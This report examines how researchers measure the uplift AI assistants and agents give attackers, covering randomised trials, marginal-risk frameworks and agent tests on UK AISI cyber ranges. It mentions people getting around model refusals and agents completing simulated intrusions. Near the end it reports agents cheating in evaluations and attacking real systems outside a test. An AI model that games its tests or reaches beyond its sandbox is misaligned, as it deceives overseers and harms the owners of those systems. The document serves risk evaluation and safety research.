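The small number of teams is a bigger problem. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would not have been trivial, since the teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. Because of its safeguards, one model also refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary searches, so the study can't show how much it would have helped without its refusals.

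Mouton and colleagues later added a team with long experience of using language models and getting around their safeguards. It got the highest score, 5.24, which Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes as almost double that of the corresponding teams. But Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's strong biology score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the model. They concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. The team's score is less reliable than the others because it started late and skipped a round of expert discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success still supports the critic on one point, that reading can matter a great deal and a baseline should not restrict it without a good reason.

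### A baseline that keeps moving

A baseline made up of existing models changes with every release. Suppose developers release a new model only if it raises novices' success rate by no more than 15% over the best model available. If each new model raises the rate by 10%, every one passes, but after ten releases the rate is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was. If 8 of 100 novices succeeded before the first release, about 21 would succeed after the tenth.

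Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but they call relying on that comparison "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", above all for open-weight models. A closed model drops out of the baseline if its developer withdraws it, but an open-weight model stays in because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own, and they want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their own scheme could miss some of this accumulated risk. It recommends the heaviest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model of fixed ability moves from the first group to the second without becoming any less useful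 to an attacker. Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in where these thresholds are set.

The moving baseline is right for a decision about one release, because withholding a model nearly identical to ten others prevents almost nothing and also keeps the model from defenders. But every developer can reason this way, and then nobody is responsible for the total risk from all the models.

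A second baseline, fixed at an earlier date, solves part of this problem. OpenAI does something similar when it compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In the example above, a fixed baseline would show the success rate rising from 8 to about 21. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to reconstruct as software and defences change, and it makes one developer's model look responsible for an increase that ten models produced together. An assessment should therefore report both how much the new model adds to the models already available and how much all of them together have changed the risk since a stated date.

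### A framework for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for working out what open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse. It has six parts. Their main cybersecurity example was the use of models to search software for flaws automatically, and their answers for it were as follows:

1. **Threat.** Who attacks, how, and with what resources? Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they use automated tools to find flaws.
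2. **Existing risk.** What could they do without open-weight models? They already had such tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks.
3. **Existing defences.** What already protects people? Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in several layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** What do the models add? Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in automating the search with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open-weight models.
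5. **Ease of defence.** How well can defenders respond to what is new? They can use models too, and models were already helping fuzzers to test more code.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** What has to be true for the answer to hold? Defenders must keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and improvements in the models must not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

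Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but with the same method they found a considerable marginal risk from open-weight models that make fake sexual images of real people. The method also requires thorough evidence. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they judged six incomplete, though not necessarily wrong.

The word "marginal" has caused confusion because in everyday English a marginal risk is a small one. When a reader thought it naive to call the risk low, Kapoor and colleagues explained that they mean the risk compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet. A marginal risk can therefore be very large. A risk can also be serious even if the model adds little to it, as with ransomware, which would still ruin companies if every language model disappeared.

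The cybersecurity finding was narrow even in 2024. It covered only the automated search for flaws using open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues said that malware needed a separate analysis and complained that people often lump different cyber threats together. Citing the paper as evidence that language models add little to hacking goes far beyond what it found. In the same year, NTIA found the marginal cyber risk of open-weight models "unclear" and thought it probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

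Later evidence has made some of the answers out of date, mainly the fourth and the sixth. In early 2024 it was reasonable to treat models as a modest addition to the fuzzers, but 24tv.ua attributes the jump in newly recorded flaws by October 2026 to automated searching. The count of flaws does not prove that the marginal risk of open-weight models is now high, because many of the people searching may be defenders and the count does not show whether they used open-weight or closed models. It does make it much harder to assume that the balance between attack and defence is stable.

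Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI, citing the danger of misuse, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer of open-weight models would have little reason to do this if it were confident that one more release added nothing to the risk.

### A checklist for stating a comparison

Other people need seven pieces of information to check a claim about how much a model adds to risk, or to compare it with another claim. The model's version matters more than people tend to assume. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, its tools or how its developer releases it. The last column lists the seven items for RAND's study.

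| Item | What to state | RAND's study |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | One model or the whole class, and whether people use it as an assistant or an agent | Two unnamed language models, used as assistants |
| Version and safeguards | The model's name and date, and which safeguards were on | Models from summer 2023 with refusals in place, which users could try to get round |
| Attacker | Skill, money and number of people | Teams of three researchers, usually with some experience of biology and of language models |
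| Baseline | Everything the comparison group could use, and everything it could not | The internet in English, without the dark web or print |
| Time allowed | Hours of work, and over how long a period | At most 80 hours each over seven weeks |
| Target | What they attack, and whether anyone defends it | Four fictional scenarios, on paper only |
| Outcome | What counts as success, and who judges it | Experts' scores from 1 to 9 for a written plan |

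## Trials with people: measuring what an assistant adds

The success rates in the examples so far are imaginary. To measure real ones, researchers ask people to attack a practice system, some with an assistant and some without, and compare how far they get. The hard part is making sure the assistant is the only important difference between the groups.

### What random assignment does

People who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a 72-hour competition in which 120 active teams used AI agents and 958 did not. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and a team that can connect an AI agent to its hacking tools is probably keener and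 more skilled than the average entrant, so it might have done better even without AI.

The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges also shrank, from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%. AI may help weaker teams more, or the weaker human-only teams may have included many people who barely tried. Hack The Box concedes in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

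*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice, who had an AI hacking framework, with 29 people who had entered a competition the year before. With only one novice, nobody can tell whether the framework or the person made the difference.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the assistant. Each participant has two possible results, one with the assistant (Y₁) and one without it (Y₀), where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The assistant's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both results, because a person can attempt a challenge for the first time only once. But random assignment should give each group about the same mix of talent, patience and experience. The success rate of the group without the assistant is then a fair estimate of how the other group would have done without it, and the difference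 between the two groups' rates estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀, which is the uplift. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used this method in a pilot study of 500 people to test whether a language model makes them more productive at work.

What participants do after random assignment can still bias a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials like these. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. If an assistant's true uplift is 18 points, but one in ten people in the control group secretly uses one, the measured uplift falls to about 16 points. Participants also know whether they have an assistant, because there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try.

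### A trial with four groups

To compare a textbook with a language model directly, researchers would need four groups of novices: one with neither, one with a textbook, one with an assistant and one with both. Everyone would attack the same practice network with the same basic tools. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed with neither, 18 with the textbook, 30 with the assistant and 34 with both.

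| Comparison | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and neither | 8 points | What does the book add on its own? |
| Assistant and neither | 20 points | What does the assistant add on its own? |
| Assistant and textbook | 12 points | Which is more useful to an attacker? |
| Both and textbook | 16 points | What does the assistant add for someone who has the book? |
| Both and assistant | 4 points | What does the book add for someone who has the assistant? |

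If the two effects were additive, having both the book and the assistant would add 28 points. In this example, having both adds only 24, so the effects overlap by 4 points, which a trial with two groups can't measure.

The researchers would have to allow enough time for reading. A novice who reads 30 pages an hour would take an eight-hour day to read 240 pages, leaving no time for hacking, so a one-day trial would be an unfair test of the book. It would be fairer to give everyone several weeks, or to hand out the books well before the test and let the assistant group practise for the same length of time. The researchers would also have to decide whether to allow the internet. If they did, people without the book could find much of its content online, and the book would appear to add less.

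A biology trial comes fairly close to including a textbook group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) let the control group use online textbooks, search engines, videos and public databases. The other group could use all of these plus language models. The trial can therefore show what the models add for people who already have access to textbooks, but not what the textbooks add.

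### Meta's trial in 2024

Meta tested how well people could hack with its Llama 3 405B model before most other developers had published anything similar. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 62 Meta employees took part. Half were experts in attacking systems. The other half counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal, so they were well ahead of a typical beginner.

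Participants spent an hour attacking one practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking another using a search engine and the model. The model had no moderation, and participants copied text between it and their terminal. Reviewers checked how many of four phases each person completed, from scanning the machine to gaining full control of it.

The 31 novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without the model and 39 of 124 with it. That is 22% more, but no novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts).

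Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because everyone used the model in the second hour. Half of each group started with one machine and half with the other, to control for any difference in difficulty between the machines. But participants had already had an hour's practice when they got the model. They may also have been tired, and some sessions overran into other meetings. One participant waited for the model to finish its long answers so that the observers would have a complete record.

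The novices' gain of 7 phases is therefore the model's effect plus the effect of going second. If practice added 7 phases, the model added nothing, but if tiredness outweighed practice for a net loss of 5 phases, the model added 12. Meta could have separated the two effects by giving half the participants the model in the first hour instead of the second. For that half, the gain with the model would be the model's effect minus the effect of going second, so averaging the two halves would cancel out the effect of order. The average could still be wrong if people learned something from the model and used it after losing access.

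Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights used three separate groups in a study of planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group planned with a model from the start, a second planned without one, and a third planned without one and then revised the plan with the model on another day. By comparing people's first attempts, the researchers avoided the problem in Meta's study. Their estimate of how much the model helped with revision still has that problem, because no group revised its plans on a second day without the model.

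Asking participants whether a model helped them can't replace a well-designed trial. In Meta's survey, 22 of the 31 novices thought they had learned faster with the model. But how much people felt the model had helped hardly correlated with how much faster they had worked.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI later commissioned RAND to run a larger, randomized trial of hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, and the rest were in control groups. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now more than a year old.

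The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Three took participants through an attack from beginning to end. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same team. The trial therefore tested assistants and not agents. It included novices and more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

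Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, which narrowed the gap between them by 13 points if the difference is real. Most estimates of AI's effect on completion were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices gained more "limited".

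In their summary of the trial, Aguirre and colleagues describe the control groups only as lacking access to AI, so the 18 points could be uplift over what people can do with the whole internet or with much less.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than help with every task. This somewhat supports the argument that an assistant keeps beginners going, though the trial can't separate motivation from skill. Researchers could try to separate them by giving some of the control group the answer to the first question. If those people then kept trying as long as the people with AI but made no further progress, early encouragement alone would not explain the uplift.

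Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because the people who finish are not a random sample. Suppose three talented novices each finish in two hours without AI. With AI, three equally talented novices each finish in one hour, and three weaker ones each finish in three. The average is two hours in both groups, so AI seems to have saved no time, although it halved the time for talented novices and enabled the weaker ones to finish. The figure of 2.2 could therefore be too low. If only a few people finished, it could easily be too high.

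The same problem affects the later questions in a chain. If AI gets less skilled people past the first question, the people who reach the last question with AI are less skilled on average than those who reach it without. Comparing only the people who reach the last question could therefore underestimate how much AI helps with it.

Even a perfect trial on these challenges would measure only part of what an assistant could do for an attacker. The three categories leave out deceptive emails, for example, and the practice systems had no active defenders. One of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift in one type of attack does not rule it out in others. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether its practice environments were realistic enough for the uplift to mean anything. Participants also don't risk prison, as real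 attackers do, and they have less to gain from succeeding.

### Trials with and without safeguards

Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial had at least one query refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups (around 39 and 16 people respectively, if about 78 had AI). Refusals slowed them down, so the trial measured the effect of the models together with their safeguards.

Meta gave its participants a model without moderation, and Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. Trials like these come closer to measuring what a model would add for someone who can get round its safeguards, or who downloads an open-weight model and removes them. Estimating what the product adds for ordinary users who run into its refusals requires a trial with safeguards on, and neither result can be used in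 place of the other.

Researchers could measure the effect of safeguards by randomly assigning people to no model, a model with safeguards, or the same model without them. If 20%, 38% and 50% of these groups succeeded, respectively, the safeguards would have removed 12 percentage points of a possible 30-point uplift. Comparing the people in RAND's trial who encountered refusals with those who didn't would be a misleading way to estimate this effect. People who got further probably asked more suspicious questions, so they could have had more refusals and still done better.

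Safeguards can also change during a trial. A researcher on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If a trial runs for months, early participants may have a more helpful assistant than later ones. Developers could prevent this by keeping one version available until the trial ends.

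### How many people a trial needs

A result is "not significant" when it is not strong enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. This can happen in a small trial even if the assistant helps a lot, so a result that is not significant does not show that the assistant has no effect. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

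As an illustration, suppose that 20% of novices can complete a challenge without an assistant and 38% can with one, which is a rise of 18 points. RAND's actual completion rates may have been quite different. For success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power. With 20% and 38%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3956 ÷ 0.0324, or about 96. Slightly more cautious versions of the formula give 99, so the trial needs about 100 people per group.

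The sample-size calculation divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so the number of people needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. The last column shows the power of a trial with only 40 people in each group, which is about how many novices RAND would have had per group if novices made up half its participants.

| Rise in success rate | People needed per group for 80% power | Power with 40 per group |
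|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | About 40 | About 82% |
| 20% to 38% | About 100 | About 43% |
| 20% to 30% | About 290 | About 18% |
| 20% to 25% | About 1,100 | About 8% |

A trial with 40 people per group would miss a real 18-point uplift more than half the time. Even if it measured exactly 18 points, the margin of error would be nearly 20 points either way, so the result would be consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 37 points. A newspaper could accurately report that the trial had found no significant uplift, and many readers would conclude that the assistant was harmless.

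Small trials also overestimate the effects they detect. With 40 people per group and success rates near these levels, a difference must be at least about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true uplift is 18 points, every significant result is an overestimate. Someone who reads only the significant results will think that assistants help more than they do.

When nobody succeeds in either group, adding more people doesn't help much unless the researchers also choose an easier task. None of Meta's 31 novices completed all four phases with the model, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%, since even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The results from RAND's two harder chains have much the same problem. They show that the assistants of 2025 did not make difficult attacks easy for most people in eight hours, but not whether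 an assistant raised the success rate from, say, 1% to 3%, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

The four-group trial would need to be even larger. Detecting the 12-point difference between the textbook and the assistant in the earlier example would take about 200 people per group, or 800 in all. Detecting the 4-point overlap would take about 3,300 per group. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, on subjects from biology to software engineering, had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000.

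### Two biology studies with different results

Hong and colleagues planned their trial carefully but had too few successes. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a series of virology tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the three main tasks, which would give them at least a 90% chance of finding a difference with about 75 people in each group.

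Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the tasks (6.6%), as did 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%). The true success rate with models could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

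Hong and colleagues found more of a difference in partial progress. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But the pattern resembles the one in the hacking trials, where Meta's novices completed more phases with the model but did not finish the attack, and RAND's gained most on the early questions.

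*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for biology tasks done on computers. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with internet access had taken four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat them on three of those. The models had safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

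The study by Zhang and colleagues was smaller and less tidy than Hong and colleagues' trial. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, while 47 people with scientific or technical training each worked only with or only without them. Some participants had tested language models before. A few found test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set of questions early. These weaknesses make the exact figure less certain, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

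The choice of models doesn't explain the difference between the studies either, since both included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The difference in tasks is a better explanation. Much of the computer study involved answering questions, which participants could get right by copying a model's correct answers. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that some people ignored good answers or didn't know how to ask for them.

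In the laboratory, participants who got a correct answer still had to do the physical work themselves. They fairly easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often made mistakes when a task required exact genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what to do with one's hands. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

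Hacking resembles both kinds of task. It happens on a computer and requires no laboratory skills, but the attacker has to carry out a long sequence of steps on a system that may respond unexpectedly, and a correct explanation is not enough to break in. The results of Meta's and RAND's trials look more like those from the laboratory, perhaps because the person had to act on the assistant's answers. An agent would remove much of that work. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to agents running newer models, the agents solved them all.

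## Tests of agents that carry out the attack themselves

The user of a textbook or an assistant must carry out every action, while an agent needs only a goal and permission to run. Researchers can therefore test an agent without recruiting anybody. They give it a target, start it and record how far it gets. They can also repeat the same attack, whereas a person who has already solved a challenge can't usefully be tested on it again.

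The drawback of these tests is that they measure what an agent can do alone, not how much more a person can do with it. An agent that succeeds alone probably helps a novice a great deal, but the novice still has to install it, choose a target and notice when it has stalled.

### RAND's challenges, without the participants

In RAND's trial for UK AISI, people had eight hours and 2025 chatbots, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges. In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. Both models were publicly available, so presumably their ordinary safeguards were on.

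Luck can't plausibly explain such a wide gap. But RAND did not randomly assign people to a chatbot or an agent, and the models in the retest were newer and could also run commands, so the retest can't separate the effects of these two changes. An agent running a 2025 model might have done badly, and a 2026 model used as a chatbot might have helped people nearly as much.

The test also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now solve the challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but the people running the agent were researchers who already knew that every challenge had a solution and could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might have kept waiting on a hung process, or stopped the agent just before it succeeded. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models often scored higher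 alone than novices did using them, so an operator can make the result worse.

One of the models also found and used the progress that a different model had made on the same system. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. The warning is fair, but the earlier progress also made that model's time and cost lower than they would have been on a fresh system.

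A trial could fill these gaps by randomly assigning novices to use either a chatbot or an agent running the same model, while researchers also ran the agent themselves. If 25% of novices succeeded with the chatbot and 60% with the agent, the agent's ability to run commands would have raised their success rate by 35 percentage points. If the researchers succeeded in 90% of their runs, the 30-point difference between them and the novices using the agent would be due to the novices' inexperience.

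### One beginner with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* tested a beginner working with an agent. The beginner, one of the study's two authors, was a computer science student who had never entered a hacking competition. Her agent ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, both now old models. She attempted five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition and solved four. The table compares her with survey respondents who had tried the same challenges.

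| Difficulty of challenge | Survey respondents who solved it | Their average time | The student's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Easy (web) | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| Easy (miscellaneous) | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour |
| Medium | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Hard | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours |

Nearly every respondent had also solved three of the four challenges she solved. Her fourth success, on the hard challenge, is more impressive, but only four respondents had tried that one. She failed all 20 of her attempts at the medium challenge, while the only expert who reported trying it solved it in one attempt that took an hour.

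In her slowest success, the agent could not use a debugging tool properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. Her experience of running and engineering computer systems, about six years of it, probably helped. A novice could easily have got stuck on the beginners' challenge.

The comparison group is also weak. Its members volunteered for the survey and reported their own times, and about seven in ten had used AI in their work. The student had practised on other challenges first, and the agent's makers had given the project support and early access. The study therefore shows that one technically able beginner could make substantial progress with an agent built on these older models, but it does not establish how often beginners would succeed.

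She also said that not knowing "how and where to start" had put her off before. This agrees with RAND's finding that AI helped novices most on the first questions. The agent gave her an overview of possible approaches and split the problems into small steps. Afterwards, she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks without it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Capture-the-flag challenges mostly test skills in isolation, while a real attack strings many together. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), UK AISI began by adapting public challenges but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. It then built its own "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks.

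AISI calls one of these ranges "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts with no login details. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones, so progress can be measured even when a run fails. The agent is a standard one with ordinary security tools.

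AISI varied both the model and the computing budget, which it measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The first two rows below come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and the other two from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
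|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, the tenfold increase added about six. If that pattern continued, it would need nearly 400 times the larger budget to average all 32 steps, so spending more was a poor substitute for using a better model. But paying for more tokens takes no technical skill, and it gets more of the attack done without the reading that extra textbooks would require.

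Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI has published two estimates of how long the attack would take a human expert, 14 hours and 20 hours.

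Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Succeeding in 3 of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 of 10 with about 26% to 88%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview may have been no better at this task. But it also completed AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier version had failed to do so.

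An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. This holds only if the victim doesn't notice the failures.

### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones shares a weakness with textbook exercises: somebody planted the flaws to be found. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its next major test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

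Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve suggest a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions, since a lower rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

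Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. Both models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only retrieves public text.

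It also supersedes the judgement in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The report described agents that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. The best agents can now keep track of their actions and recover from such errors, at least on test networks.

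But a setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. This meant they skipped most of the delivery stage in the NCSC's four-stage model of an attack. The Last Ones also begins after the attacker has gained access, so neither result shows that an agent can get into a company from outside. AISI plans to test future versions of Zero Energy from both starting positions.

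AISI did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker. A novice with GPT-6.2 Astra might do about as well as the agent alone, if they could get it into the network and leave it to work, but there is no randomised comparison here to check that assumption. A network expert with the same agent might do better.

### Whether the agents had seen the answers

People often publish solutions to hacking challenges, and these solutions can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. An agent that uses the model may then solve those challenges from memory and do much worse on new ones.

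In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) argue that published solutions to similar problems are a large part of why AI can solve some challenges and not others. They say the web challenges that AI still can't solve have no such published solution, and that this protection weakens once someone publishes one. Their evidence is mostly their own observation of competitions, along with published test results and three interviews.

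Results from one live competition, Insomni'hack, also give reason to doubt that memory explains all of the agents' success. The top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the tools could not take in, a game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. The agents may have recognised familiar types of flaw in the 27 they solved, but new challenges in a live competition should not yet have published solutions.

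When a model remembers the answer to a test, its success shows little about whether it can reason about unfamiliar systems. But an attacker who uses a known flaw to break into a small company does not care whether the agent worked out the method or remembered it. Contamination is therefore a stronger objection to claims about well-protected targets than to claims about neglected ones.

To make it unlikely that models have already read the solutions, testers usually write new tests and keep them private. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, bases its *CyScenarioBench* scenarios on real incidents. It works out what decisions the attackers faced, then builds new networks around similar decisions, with simulated employees and defensive monitoring. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check whether they are as realistic as the firm claims. Irregular concedes that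 no simulation fully reproduces a live system with real people defending it.

Another way to reduce the role of memory is to test models on current products in which nobody has planted a flaw. Irregular did this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, giving the model security objectives on off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. The tasks have no set path to recall, so the test depends less on memory than an old competition does, though a memorised solution could still help if a product had a known flaw. The model also failed most of the medium tasks, which shows limits that the perfect scores on Zero Energy do not.

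The Zero Energy test is good evidence against the objection that models succeed by copying known solutions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range on its first use, so no earlier model's attempt could have leaked into the training data. AISI also switched off the internet, so the models could not look up help during the test. The models surely knew a great deal about the products in the network, but so would any competent attacker.

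An agent may also pass a test without solving the intended problem. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal through a fault in the test shows some ingenuity, but not the skill that the researchers meant to measure. Internet access makes this harder to rule out, and AISI says that it was standard in its cyber testing until an incident in which agents attacked real systems outside the test. Researchers can look for such shortcuts in the agents' records, but this takes a long time when the median run is 73 million tokens, as it was for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

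### Nobody was defending the network

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. The lack of defenses matters more for a long attack than a short one. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, an agent that would otherwise always succeed would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 1% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A real agent tries many things that fail, so it has more than 32 chances to be detected.

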